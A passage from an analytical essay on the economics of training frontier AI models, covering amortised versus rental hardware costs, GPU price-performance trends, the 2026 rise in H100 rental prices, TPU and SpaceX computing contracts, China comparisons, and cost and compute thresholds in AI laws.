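The study's acquisition and amortised figures both cover servers and networking, and the amortised figure also covers electricity. They leave out the data centre, its operating staff, maintenance, and interest on any loan used to buy the hardware. A rental price covers these indirectly, because the provider has to recover them from its customers. None of the three figures includes the cost of acquiring training data or researchers' pay, although the study estimated staff costs separately for four models.

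Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives an idea of how much the missing items matter. It puts a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, with servers accounting for 60% of the total cost of ownership. These figures are for a stylised facility that a large US cloud company owns and fills with Nvidia's GB200 systems. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and $35 billion in capital costs, or $32 billion per gigawatt.

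Epoch AI uses a capital recovery factor to put up-front and running costs on the same scale. The factor converts a purchase price into equal yearly payments that cover the price and a return on the money tied up in it, so the total includes financing, which Cottier and colleagues' method leaves out. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. The whole facility costs about $8.5 billion a year. For the example's $1.17 billion cluster, a factor of 0.24 gives $281 million a year, or $77 million for 100 days. This is less than Cottier and colleagues' $103 million, despite the added financing, because Epoch AI spreads the price of the servers over a longer life.

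Buildings add much more to the barrier to entry than to the cost of one run. Epoch AI's totals imply that buildings and grid connections account for roughly $14 billion of the $38 billion, or $14 million per megawatt. The example's 29,250 H100s are rated at 37 megawatts in total, so housing them would add about $500 million to the $1.17 billion for hardware. With the factor of 0.13, however, those buildings add only about $19 million to the cost of a 100-day run.

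The assumed life of the hardware affects the cost more than any of these additions. Epoch AI calculates that the one-gigawatt facility would cost about $13 billion a year if the servers lasted three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven. Nobody yet knows how long the GB200 systems will stay useful, so the cost of any model trained on them is also uncertain.

### The costliest runs of 2025 and 2026

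The most expensive model in Epoch AI's cost table is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about $500 million in 2023 dollars. That is 12.5 times the $40 million for GPT-4, which was released a little over two years earlier, so cost grew about three times a year between them. This rate falls between the study's 2.4 times a year and the 3.5 times in Epoch AI's latest trend figures. It is consistent with both estimates, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

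In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's cost by two methods. The first multiplied 246 million H100-hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per hour. The second added the depreciation of purchased chips to the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Both gave a median of $490 million. The twofold gap between rental and amortised cost in the 2024 study had disappeared, at least at 2025 H100 prices. This agreement is weak evidence that $490 million is right, because both methods use the same estimate of chip-hours, which Epoch AI derived from xAI's often vague public statements.

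The chip-hours also seem low for Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Dividing the FLOP by the chip-hours gives 565 teraFLOP/s per H100, or 57% of the chip's 16-bit peak, which is above the usual range for large runs. xAI may have done part of the training in 8-bit format, or one of the two estimates may be wrong. If the run had lasted 100 days, it would have needed about 102,500 H100s, costing $4.1 billion at the example's price of $40,000 each.

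OpenAI's GPT-4.5 may have cost nearly as much. Epoch AI used wide ranges for GPT-4.5's cluster size, training duration and hourly price. Multiplying the three low values gives $130 million, multiplying the three high values gives $1.2 billion, and multiplying the geometric midpoints gives about $390 million. The midpoint estimate is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate of about $500 million for the final training runs of all the models, including GPT-4.5, in its analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending.

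There are no good estimates for individual models released in 2026. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the highest training cost in Epoch AI's database. As of July 2026, that record was still roughly ten times GPT-4's cost, about the level Grok 4 had set. Epoch AI also still describes Grok 4 as the largest known training run. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, cites estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for individual training programmes at the 2026 frontier but gives no figure for any particular model.

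The flat record since Grok 4 probably reflects missing information more than a halt in spending. Epoch AI tracks more than 3,600 models, but it relies on information that developers and others make public. Stanford HAI found that training duration was missing for several of the most resource-intensive recent systems, which makes it harder to estimate the chip-hours needed to calculate both rental and amortised cost.

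Developers now have access to facilities that could support much more expensive runs. At Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion a year for a one-gigawatt data centre, using the whole facility for 100 days would cost about $2.3 billion, nearly five times the estimate for Grok 4.

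## How changes in the price of computing distort spending trends

Spending grows at the same rate as training compute only while the price of computing stays constant, which it rarely does. For most of the past decade computing got cheaper, so spending grew more slowly than compute. In 2026 the rental price of AI chips rose sharply, so spending grew faster than compute.

### What a dollar buys

The usual measure of price-performance divides a chip's peak speed by its purchase price. At $26,000, the price Epoch AI uses for 2025, an H100 provides 38 gigaFLOP/s per dollar with 16-bit numbers. A developer that rents chips can instead divide the operations a chip performs in an hour by the hourly price. At $2 an hour, the example run gets about 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. The purchase measure changes when Nvidia releases a faster chip or changes its prices, while the rental measure also changes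 when demand for existing chips rises.

The measured price of computing also depends on the number format. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speeds throughout, which makes old and new chips comparable but leaves out the faster, less precise formats that developers now train in.

Early estimates also used 32-bit speeds. In 2022, Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs and found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. The doubling time was 2.07 years for GPUs common in machine-learning research and 2.95 years for the fastest GPUs at any given time. Later work put the improvement at a factor of 1.38 a year (0.14 orders of magnitude), and Cottier and colleagues used this rate to depreciate hardware.

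*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 Nvidia chips released between 2007 and 2025. Peak 16-bit speed grew by a factor of 1.62 a year, but launch prices rose by 15% a year, so speed per dollar grew by a factor of only 1.41 a year. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so the series uses 32-bit speeds for older chips. The trend therefore includes a one-off jump of roughly tenfold from the introduction of 16-bit hardware in 2016 and tensor cores (circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices) in 2017.

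*To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI-generated content, reports that the price of 16-bit computing speed fell by 30% a year, so a dollar bought 1.43 times as much as the year before. The price fell faster, by 41% a year, when each chip was counted at the lowest precision its tensor cores support, so a dollar bought 1.7 times as much.

The latest measured rate, from Epoch AI, is 1.49 times a year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.36 to 1.66. Epoch AI weights each chip by the amount spent on it and multiplies operations by the number of bits, so that lower precision doesn't automatically count as progress.

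| Estimate | Number format | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2022), all GPUs | 32-bit | 1.33 times | 2.5 years |
| Rate used by Cottier and colleagues | 32-bit | 1.38 times | 2.2 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 32-bit | 1.31 times | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 16-bit where available | 1.41 times | 2.0 years |
| *To Store or To Regenerate?* | 16-bit | 1.43 times | 1.9 years |
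| *To Store or To Regenerate?* | lowest supported | 1.7 times | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | adjusted for bits | 1.49 times | 1.7 years |

The growth rate of 1.49 times a year in price-performance is an average over very uneven progress. Price-performance grew by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By the last quarter of 2025, two Blackwell products, the GB200 and GB300, accounted for 79% of the spending in the data. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 1.40 times a year, so the estimate also depends on how the trend is fitted.

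The bit adjustment may also overstate the performance of the newest chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the B300 is 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8 bits, whereas halving the bits usually doubles the speed. Its rating in bit-operations is therefore about 56% higher at 4 bits than at 8 bits. Epoch AI's rating for the closely related GB300 appears to include this increase, which only benefits developers that can train in 4-bit format.

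### Why compute seems to outrun its price

Epoch AI recommends 4 to 5 times a year as a summary of growth in frontier training compute. Cottier and colleagues found that amortised training cost grew 2.4 times a year. Dividing the first rate by the second implies that operations per dollar rose by a factor of 1.7 to 2.1 a year. Chip price-performance improved by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which accounts for a factor of only 1.38.

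If $140 million buys 10^26 FLOP today, it would buy 5 × 10^26 FLOP in five years with FLOP per dollar growing by a factor of 1.38 a year, but about 4 × 10^27 FLOP with growth by a factor of 2.1 a year.

Lower precision and tensor cores explain part of the gap. Cottier and colleagues point out that their rate of 1.38 excludes one-off gains from both, and their price list gives an idea of how large those gains were. In 2014, Nvidia's K80 offered 8 teraFLOP/s at 32 bits for $5,000. In 2020, the A100 offered 312 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits for $15,000. Speed per dollar therefore grew 13-fold, or 1.6 times a year. Growth then slowed to about 1.2 times a year between the release dates of the A100 and the H100, which offered 1.6 times as much 16-bit speed per dollar at Epoch AI's 2023 price of $30,000. From the K80 to the H100, the average was just under 1.5 times a year.

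Utilisation may add a little more. It grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year, according to Epoch AI, though the data are sparse and the uncertainty interval includes no growth. Multiplying 1.5 by 1.1 gives about 1.6, just short of the bottom of the range. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so it can't add to the trend for long.

The rest of the gap probably comes from dividing growth rates for different sets of models. Since 2018, frontier compute has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year in Epoch AI's preferred analysis, which excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind built both to play the board game Go, and most of their compute went into simulating games. Including them lowers the growth rate to 3.3 times a year, and Epoch AI's table of training costs does include them. Dividing 3.3 by 2.4 gives 1.38, the same as the rate for chips. The match is partly luck, since the 3.3 covers only the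 years after 2018 and the 2.4 covers growth since 2016.

Google's TPUs also distort the comparison, because Cottier and colleagues estimate that they cost Google about $5,000 a chip in every generation. Using the growth rate of 3.0 for models not trained on TPUs lowers the implied growth in operations per dollar to between 1.3 and 1.7.

Data on the hardware and duration of training runs support the higher estimate of cost growth. Epoch AI found that chip speed grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips in a run by 1.69 and training time by 1.53. Together, the increases in chips and training time raised chip-hours by a factor of 2.6 a year. If the price of a chip-hour also rose 15% a year, in line with Nvidia's launch prices, total cost would grow by a factor of 3.0 a year, matching the estimate without TPUs. Training compute in the same analysis grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, which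 implies that each dollar bought 1.4 times as many operations each year. This check is rough because developers disclose different details about different models.

A cleaner test compares compute and cost for the same models. In Epoch AI's cost table, training OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) used 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP and cost $2 million, while training Grok 4 (2025) used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and cost $500 million. Compute grew about 1,600-fold while cost grew 250-fold, so FLOP per dollar rose 6.5-fold, or by a factor of 1.44 per year. Rounding in GPT-3's cost alone could put that annual factor between 1.36 and 1.50.

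Both models were trained on GPUs. If the comparison ended instead with Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which used 5 × 10^25 FLOP and cost $30 million, FLOP per dollar would appear to almost double each year. Most of the difference would come from switching to chips priced near their production cost.

The evidence as a whole favours growth in FLOP per dollar of about 1.4 to 1.5 times a year. The higher range of 1.7 to 2.1 results mostly from mismatched samples, and using it to convert future budgets into FLOP would overestimate compute.

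### The price rise of 2026

The rental price of an H100 fell for more than two years. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the middle half of one-year contract prices at $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in early 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. At the midpoints of those ranges, the example run would have cost $214 million in early 2023 and $119 million in October 2025. Most people in the market expected the price to keep falling as Blackwell chips, which compute more cheaply, became available.

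The midpoint rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, which raised the cost of the example run to $165 million with no change in FLOP. Some providers renewed H100 contracts at the same rates customers had agreed to two or three years earlier, according to SemiAnalysis.

SemiAnalysis names rising demand as one cause. In late 2025, companies were using more openly downloadable models and serving more users. Image and video generators then added to demand, along with software agents that work through long, multi-step tasks. Annualised revenue at Anthropic, whose coding agent was among the most popular, rose from $9 billion to more than $30 billion in one quarter. AI developers also renewed their leases on older clusters, which kept those chips off the market.

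Rising memory prices restricted supply at the same time. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of memory were heading towards four times their level a year earlier for LPDDR5 and five times for DDR5. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the parts. This lowered the expected returns on new clusters, and some operators delayed or abandoned them. Expensive memory could therefore push up the rent on existing H100s, even though their owners had paid for the memory in them years before.

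Memory also makes up a growing share of the component costs of AI chips themselves, at 63% in Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis, up from 52% in early 2024. Some of the increase reflects larger quantities of memory as well as higher prices, since the original H100 had 80 gigabytes and a B300 has 270.

It is hard to say how much of the rise in rents came from memory prices and how much from demand. SemiAnalysis reports that demand for H100s was already strong before memory prices jumped in January, which suggests that the jump made an existing shortage worse. Its survey of more than 100 participants gives it good access to the market, but it also sells price data and helps arrange rentals.

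Since spring, prices have stayed well above their 2025 low without a clear trend. LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* reports that an index from the data company Ornn peaked at $2.94 on 25 May 2026 and then fell by 3% to 9%. By mid-October, the index of completed rentals that EconoTimes cited was at $2.74. Advertised prices in November were higher, with medians of $3.26 for reserved H100s and $3.92 for on-demand ones, according to *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026). At those prices, the example run would cost $229 million or $275 million, respectively.

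Epoch AI's price-performance series doesn't capture this reversal because it ends in 2025 and, apart from the H100 and H200, assigns each chip a single price for the whole period. A dollar spent on one-year H100 contracts bought 28% less computing in March 2026 than in October 2025. If a developer renting H100s at those two prices had increased its budget 3.5-fold, its compute would have grown 2.5-fold. Applying the purchase-price trend of 1.49 to the same budget would have predicted 5.2-fold growth.

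### Why price indexes disagree

From October 2025 to March 2026, the midpoint price of one-year H100 contracts rose by 38%, while SemiAnalysis' composite index fell from $2.84 to $2.80. The composite combines prices from clouds and marketplaces with survey data on contracts. On-demand customers rent by the hour with no commitment, at a fixed price that providers seldom change. When demand rises, the chips sell out first, and the price may rise much later. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February 2026, so customers may have been unable to rent them at the advertised price.

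The way the composite is built also makes it less volatile. It gives large cloud providers more weight, carries old prices forward for a limited time when a source has no new data, and rejects implausible jumps. These rules keep out errors, but they may also delay the appearance of a real price rise in the composite.

Contract prices are harder to observe because buyers and sellers negotiate them privately. Spot prices apply to spare capacity that the provider can take back at short notice. Sarı puts the typical spot discount from on-demand prices at 46% for a group of chips that includes the H100. A run on spot chips may need restarting, so the discount overstates the saving. Large training runs need thousands of chips to stay available at the same time, so contract prices are the best guide to their cost.

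The type of rental can change which chip looks cheaper per unit of computing. In Sarı's November data, an on-demand B300 cost 2.4 times as much as an H100 and had 2.3 times the peak 16-bit speed, so it offered slightly less computing per dollar. At reserved prices, it cost 1.5 times as much and offered 48% more computing per dollar. The median prices come from different groups of providers, so neither comparison is exact.

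Changes in the mix of chips can look like changes in price. Sarı's median for recently released GPUs rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The later figure is the midpoint between the two middle prices, $2.92 for AMD's MI300X and $7.99 for Nvidia's B200. The B300 was more expensive than both, and a consumer card was cheaper. The B300 didn't exist in October 2024, so at least part of the increase came from the arrival of faster, more expensive chips.

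Price indexes for the same chip can also differ. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, a guide to price data from the company Silicon Data, compares Silicon Data's H100 index with Ornn's in May 2026. Silicon Data's index rose gently to $2.64, while Ornn's jumped to about $3.20 and then dropped to $2.63. LeoDex gives Ornn's record as $2.94, so the height of the peak is uncertain. Combining two such indexes in one spending series could introduce a false price change.

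### What a deflator can correct

The standard way to compare spending across years is to adjust it with a consumer price index, which tracks what households pay for goods and services. The adjusted figure measures how much of these a training budget could have bought, but not how much computing.

Adjusting for inflation makes little difference for AI chips. Price-performance in Epoch AI's series grew by 45% a year before the adjustment and 49% after it, which implies inflation of less than 3% a year. At that rate, the example run's cost of $165 million in March 2026 equals about $163 million in October 2025 dollars, still far above the $119 million it would have cost in October.

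A deflator for computing would track the price of a fixed amount of training work, such as 10^18 operations at 16-bit precision. It would need prices customers actually paid, for contracts of the same length, and utilisation figures for each kind of chip.

New chips make it difficult to build a price index for computing. An index that tracked only the prices of existing chips would miss most of the improvement in performance per dollar. In Epoch AI's data, the H100's performance per dollar rose by only 12% between early 2024 and late 2025, while the average across all purchases more than doubled because buyers moved to newer chips. A simple average of hourly prices would treat the higher price of a faster chip as inflation. A good deflator would have to adjust for speed, memory and networking, since memory and networking affect how much of a chip's speed a large training run can use.

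With a base price of $2 per chip-hour, an ideal deflator would turn both $119 million and $165 million into $140 million. Deflating adds no information when a run's FLOP count is available, since deflated spending is just that count multiplied by a constant. It would be more useful for budgets with no published FLOP count, such as the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024.

### Whether the shortage will last

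In 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that compute could become much more expensive because better models earn more from the same chips. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, while the compute available to AI labs had been growing threefold. If both trends continued, revenue per unit of compute would have to rise 3.3-fold a year. Labs could do this by raising their margins or by shifting chips from research to serving customers. Otherwise the price of compute would have to rise.

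Patel thinks all three are already happening, but that the first two have limits. Labs want to keep chips for training better models. He estimates that Anthropic's margin on serving its best model is already above 80%, and thinks margins would have to reach the mid-90s by the end of 2027 for higher margins alone to absorb the growth. The arithmetic is right, since costs equal to 20% of revenue would shrink to 6%, but the result depends heavily on revenue growth. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, a margin of 88% would be enough and chip prices wouldn't need to rise. Patel doesn't claim that tenfold growth must continue.

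For an upper estimate, Patel imagines a model as capable as a human software engineer running on one H100. At current pay, that chip could rent for more than $250,000 a year, or about $28.50 an hour. Patel calls this 15 times the spot price, though it is closer to ten times October's spot price of $2.74. At that rate, the example training run would cost $2 billion. Adding millions of artificial engineers might reduce the value of each one, but Patel points out that skilled immigration doesn't generally lower wages in the long run. He concedes that a shock this large and fast might be different.

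Higher chip prices would favor the leading labs. The extra computing a weaker model needs to get the same result would cost more, so customers would pay a larger premium for the most efficient model. Low-value uses, such as generating short videos, would become unaffordable.

The argument also depends on supply being slow to respond. Patel breaks the threefold annual growth in labs' compute into factors of 1.4 from better chips, 1.2 from new factories and 1.8 from manufacturing capacity taken from other products. He expects the last source to start running out by the end of 2027, when AI would take 86% of output from one of the most advanced chip processes, up from 60%. Without it, growth would fall to about 1.7 times a year. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that supply growth has already slowed, with the computing power of newly sold AI chips growing 2.5-fold a year, compared with about sixfold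 in 2023.

One reader replied that software is a special case because AI can do nearly all of the work on a computer, while drug development has to wait for human trials no matter how capable the model is. The reader suggested that the value of an H100 might fall from $250,000 a year to $50,000 once coding agents were common. That would still be $5.70 an hour, twice October's price, and the example run would cost $400 million at that rate. The reader accepted the argument about limited supply and thought it was the stronger part of the case.

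Another reader objected that Chinese open-weight models offer similar services at a fraction of the cost. This is a good argument against very high margins at Anthropic and OpenAI, but a weaker one against expensive chips, because open models need chips too. SemiAnalysis lists their popularity as one cause of the chip shortage.

Past prices support the sceptics better. Patel cites the biologist Paul Ehrlich's bet with the economist Julian Simon that a basket of metals would become more expensive during the 1980s, which Ehrlich lost. But Patel argues that chip supply is less flexible than mining, and that Ehrlich would have won in some other decades. The H100's price history is more relevant. SemiAnalysis describes a similar shortage in 2023 and 2024, yet one-year H100 contract prices fell by more than 40% between early 2023 and October 2025.

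SemiAnalysis nevertheless expected prices to keep rising in 2026, because companies that expect a shortage rush to secure hardware, which makes the shortage worse. It said the arrival of large GB300 clusters would be one test of that view. Higher prices through 2027 seem plausible if Patel's supply figures are right, but a tenfold rise would require both much more capable models and factories that can't catch up with demand. Patel himself expects computing to become cheap again eventually. According to LeoDex, Ornn and the exchange operator ICE plan to offer futures on H100 and H200 rental prices, which would let both sides bet on their forecasts.

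## Why developers pay different prices for the same computation

The price of computing also differs between buyers on the same day. The consultancy IntuitionLabs collected 2026 prices for the H100 that ranged from $1.49 an hour on small clouds to about $12 at the largest providers. Google Cloud's list price was $11.06. The example run of 10^26 FLOP takes 70.2 million chip-hours, so it would cost $105 million at the lowest price and $776 million at Google's. Large developers seldom pay list prices, though, because some use chips they designed themselves and the rest negotiate.

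### Google's own chips

Google trains its Gemini models on tensor processing units (TPUs), which it designs with the chip company Broadcom. For years Google rented TPUs to customers but did not sell them, so there was no purchase price to look up. Cottier and colleagues therefore made a low and a high estimate.

The low estimate of the TPU v4's cost starts from the cost of manufacturing an H100 server, about $8,665 per chip. This is multiplied by 0.28, because the TPU v4 has 28% of the H100's speed, and by 1.48, because computing was more expensive in 2021, when the TPU v4 came out. The result is about $3,600 per chip for a TPU server and $2,203 for the chip alone. This estimate leaves out Google's research spending, its smaller production volumes and the extra cost of working with Broadcom. The high estimate, $12,119, is what a GPU of similar performance would have sold for, including the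 seller's markup. Cottier and colleagues used the geometric mean, $5,176, which differs from each estimate by a factor of about 2.3.

At that chip price, the estimated amortised cost of training Gemini 1.0 Ultra is $30 million. Stanford's 2024 AI Index used cloud rental prices and estimated $191 million, more than six times as much. For GPT-4, the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of only two.

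A rough calculation shows where the gap comes from. Servers and networking raise the cost of a $5,176 chip to about $10,400. If training began two years after the TPU v4 came out, the study's depreciation rate would have cut the hardware's value to about $5,500, and each hour of use would have cost about 20 cents in depreciation. Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 125 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, for a hardware cost of $25 million. The AI Index figure implies a price of about $1.50 per chip-hour. A rental price also covers buildings and profit, and it needn't fall as fast as the hardware's assumed value.

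Uncertainty about TPU prices can't explain the whole gap. Even at the full GPU-equivalent price, the $30 million estimate would rise only to about $70 million. The study's 90% interval for models trained on TPUs runs from a fifth to five times the central estimate, which here means $6 million to $150 million. Google probably spent far less than $191 million on the final run, but how much less is unclear.

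More information is available for estimating the cost of newer TPUs. Epoch AI now estimates what Google pays per chip by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the cost of the components. SemiAnalysis's *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) estimates that, compared with Nvidia's GB200, the seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, costs Google 44% less to own and run and costs customers up to 30% less to rent from Google. Ironwood's peak speed is about 10% lower, so the savings per peak operation are about 38% for Google and up to about 22% for customers.

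*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) puts Google's own cost at $1.03 per Ironwood chip-hour. At 40% utilisation of the chip's 16-bit peak of about 2,300 teraFLOP/s, the example run would take 30 million chip-hours and cost Google $31 million.

### Whether a seller's profit counts as effort

Most developers pay a chip seller's profit margin as well as the cost of production. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* compares that cost with reported selling prices of $30,000 to $40,000, which implies a gross margin of about 80% on the chip. The estimate leaves out research, software and networking, and Epoch AI expects lower margins on complete servers, which bring in most of the revenue. Nvidia reported a company-wide gross margin of 75.0% for the quarter to July 2026.

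Under the study's formula, the example run's hardware cost is $103 million, including about $84 million for servers. At the manufacturing cost of $8,665 per chip, the servers' share would be only $22 million. The difference of roughly $60 million goes to Nvidia and other suppliers.

The developer pays that $60 million like any other expense, so it belongs in a measure of willingness to pay. For society as a whole, much of the margin is a transfer from one company's shareholders to another's, although part of it pays for the engineering behind the chips. That seems to be a reason to subtract the margin when measuring the resources that went into a model.

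Subtracting the whole margin understates the cost of training when chips are scarce, because training then uses hours that other customers would have rented. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* recommends using Google's own cost to analyse the economics of Google's services and the customer's cost to decide whether to buy TPUs, but Google's own cost can be too low for the same reason. In late 2025, Google couldn't install TPUs as fast as it wanted and outside demand was heavy, so an hour of internal use could cost Google the rent a customer would have paid, which was more than $1.03.

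### Long contracts, credits and shares

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI, so their costs depend on what they negotiate. One company can get the same chip on two sets of terms. Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic agreed to buy 400,000 Ironwood chips for about $10 billion ($25,000 each) and to rent another 600,000 through Google Cloud for $42 billion ($70,000 each). The purchase price covers finished racks, but Anthropic must pay separately for the data centre, electricity and upkeep. If the rental lasted five years, it would cost $1.60 per chip-hour.

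Suppliers also invest in their customers. Google bought shares in Anthropic to spread the use of TPUs beyond its own business, accepting a 15% cap on its stake and no voting rights. Nvidia said in 2025 that it would invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which would buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, GamesBeat reported.

Patel and colleagues think Nvidia offers to invest in its largest customers instead of cutting prices because price cuts would lower its margins and alarm its shareholders. They estimate that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips through such investment before it had installed any TPUs, because it could threaten to switch to them.

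The saving a developer gets when its computing supplier also invests in it is hard to measure. If a developer buys $140 million of computing and the supplier buys $42 million of the developer's shares at a fair price, the computing still costs $140 million. The developer gets a discount only if the supplier pays more for the shares than other investors would. An estimate that treats the whole investment as a discount therefore overstates the saving.

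Cloud credits, which a provider can offer in exchange for shares, raise a similar problem. The developer can spend them only with that provider, at its prices. At $4 per chip-hour, $140 million of credits would cover half of the example run. A developer that could rent the same chips elsewhere for $2 per chip-hour should value those credits at $70 million.

### What Google pays SpaceX

Google also rents Nvidia chips from a competitor, SpaceX, which acquired the AI company xAI in February 2026 and leases out part of its Colossus data centres. According to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026), Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs from October 2026 to June 2029. At an average of 730 hours a month, that is about $11.46 per chip-hour.

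Dwarkesh Patel describes the chips as a mix of GB200s and GB300s and the price as roughly twice the spot rate. The example run would take 27.8 million chip-hours on these chips, assuming a 16-bit peak of 2,500 teraFLOP/s and 40% utilisation. It would cost $318 million, ten times what it would cost Google on its own Ironwood chips.

Google has good reasons to pay more for some of its computing. A large data centre can take years to build. SpaceX can charge a premium because its capacity is available immediately, according to a Moody's analyst in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Engadget's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month* reports that Google needs the chips for Gemini Enterprise, a product for businesses. The SpaceX contract is therefore better evidence of how much Google values extra chips than of how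 much Google spends on training.

Twice the spot rate is also only slightly above the ordinary on-demand price. At the typical spot discount of 46% that Sarı reports, on-demand chips cost 1.85 times the spot price. IntuitionLabs gives a range of $10.50 to $27 per GPU-hour for full GB200 racks, and the price Google pays is near the bottom of it. Still, a customer renting 110,000 chips for 33 months would normally expect a large discount, so Google seems to be paying a premium.

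Google may be paying part of that premium for flexibility. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* quotes terms that let either side end the contract on 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026. If SpaceX delivers the chips, Google's firm commitment is about six months of fees, or $5.5 billion, rather than the headline $30 billion. Google was also an early investor in SpaceX and has an executive on SpaceX's board, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Google Are Paying SpaceX $2.17 Billion Every Month*. SpaceX disclosed the contract a week before its planned stock-market listing.

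Anthropic has a similar contract with SpaceX, at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the number of GPUs at roughly 325,000, which makes the price $5.27 per chip-hour, less than half of Google's. The website Live in the Future reports just over 220,000 GPUs for the same fee, or about $7.80 per chip-hour. However, the website describes only the first Colossus site, while the SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026) covers both sites.

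Anthropic didn't necessarily get a better deal, because its chips include older H100s and H200s. Google pays about $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour, based on 16-bit speed. Anthropic's price on the same basis can't be calculated exactly because SpaceX hasn't published the full mix of chips.

### Chinese and American spending

Comparisons between countries are even harder, because export controls limit which chips a developer can buy. In its outlook for the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China. If Chinese developers can't freely buy new Nvidia chips, valuing their chip-hours at American rental prices shows what a training run would have cost an American company, not what they paid. DeepSeek valued its chip-hours this way, assuming $2 per H800-hour.

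Export controls can also create costs that don't appear in the price of a chip. Nvidia designed the H800 for China under an earlier version of the rules, with slower links between chips than the H100 has. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle communication, according to the company's technical report on V3. This took skilled work and about 15% of the units, but added nothing to the FLOP count.

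With domestic chips, software and networking could matter as much as the purchase price. If a Chinese chip cost the same per peak operation as an H100 but ran at 30% utilisation instead of 40%, the example run would cost $187 million instead of $140 million. Subsidies lower the developer's bill, but the country still pays for the factories and power stations.

Electricity prices have a much smaller effect. Electricity accounts for $6 million of the example run's $110 million amortised cost, so halving its price would save $3 million. A chip that used twice as much electricity per operation would cancel that saving. Cheap power probably matters more to how many chips a country can run than to the cost of each training run.

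Converting a Chinese developer's spending into dollars at the market exchange rate is appropriate for imported chips, which sell at world prices. But a dollar converted into yuan at that rate buys roughly twice as much in China as it does in the United States, so the conversion understates the effort that goes into local staff and construction. A single dollar total mixes both kinds of spending. FLOP is the better unit for comparing how much training Chinese and American models received.

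### Thresholds in law

A law based on what developers actually spend would treat identical runs differently. By the estimates above, 10^26 FLOP costs Google $31 million on its own chips and $318 million on SpaceX's. Lawmakers have dealt with this by assuming a standard price or by leaving training cost out of their laws.

| Law | Operations | Money |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | More than 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million |
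| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | More than 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | None |

SB 1047 valued computing at the average market price of cloud computing when training began, so it didn't matter who owned the chips. A run just above 10^26 FLOP on H100s, at 40% utilisation, would have exceeded the $100 million threshold at any price above $1.42 per chip-hour. The same run in 8-bit format would have cost $70 million at $2 per chip-hour and been exempt. The bill left developers to reasonably assess the average price, but didn't specify whether to average contract, on-demand or spot prices.

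The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, presented the dollar test as protection for start-ups and academics. An operation threshold alone would cover smaller and smaller developers as computing got cheaper. If price-performance improved by a factor of 1.49 a year, the $140 million example run would cost $94 million a year later and fall outside the bill. The bill adjusted the $100 million threshold only for consumer inflation, so the amount of training developers could do without being covered would have grown almost as fast as price-performance.

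Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He warned that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. His objection applies to both training cost and training compute, since neither measures what a model can do.

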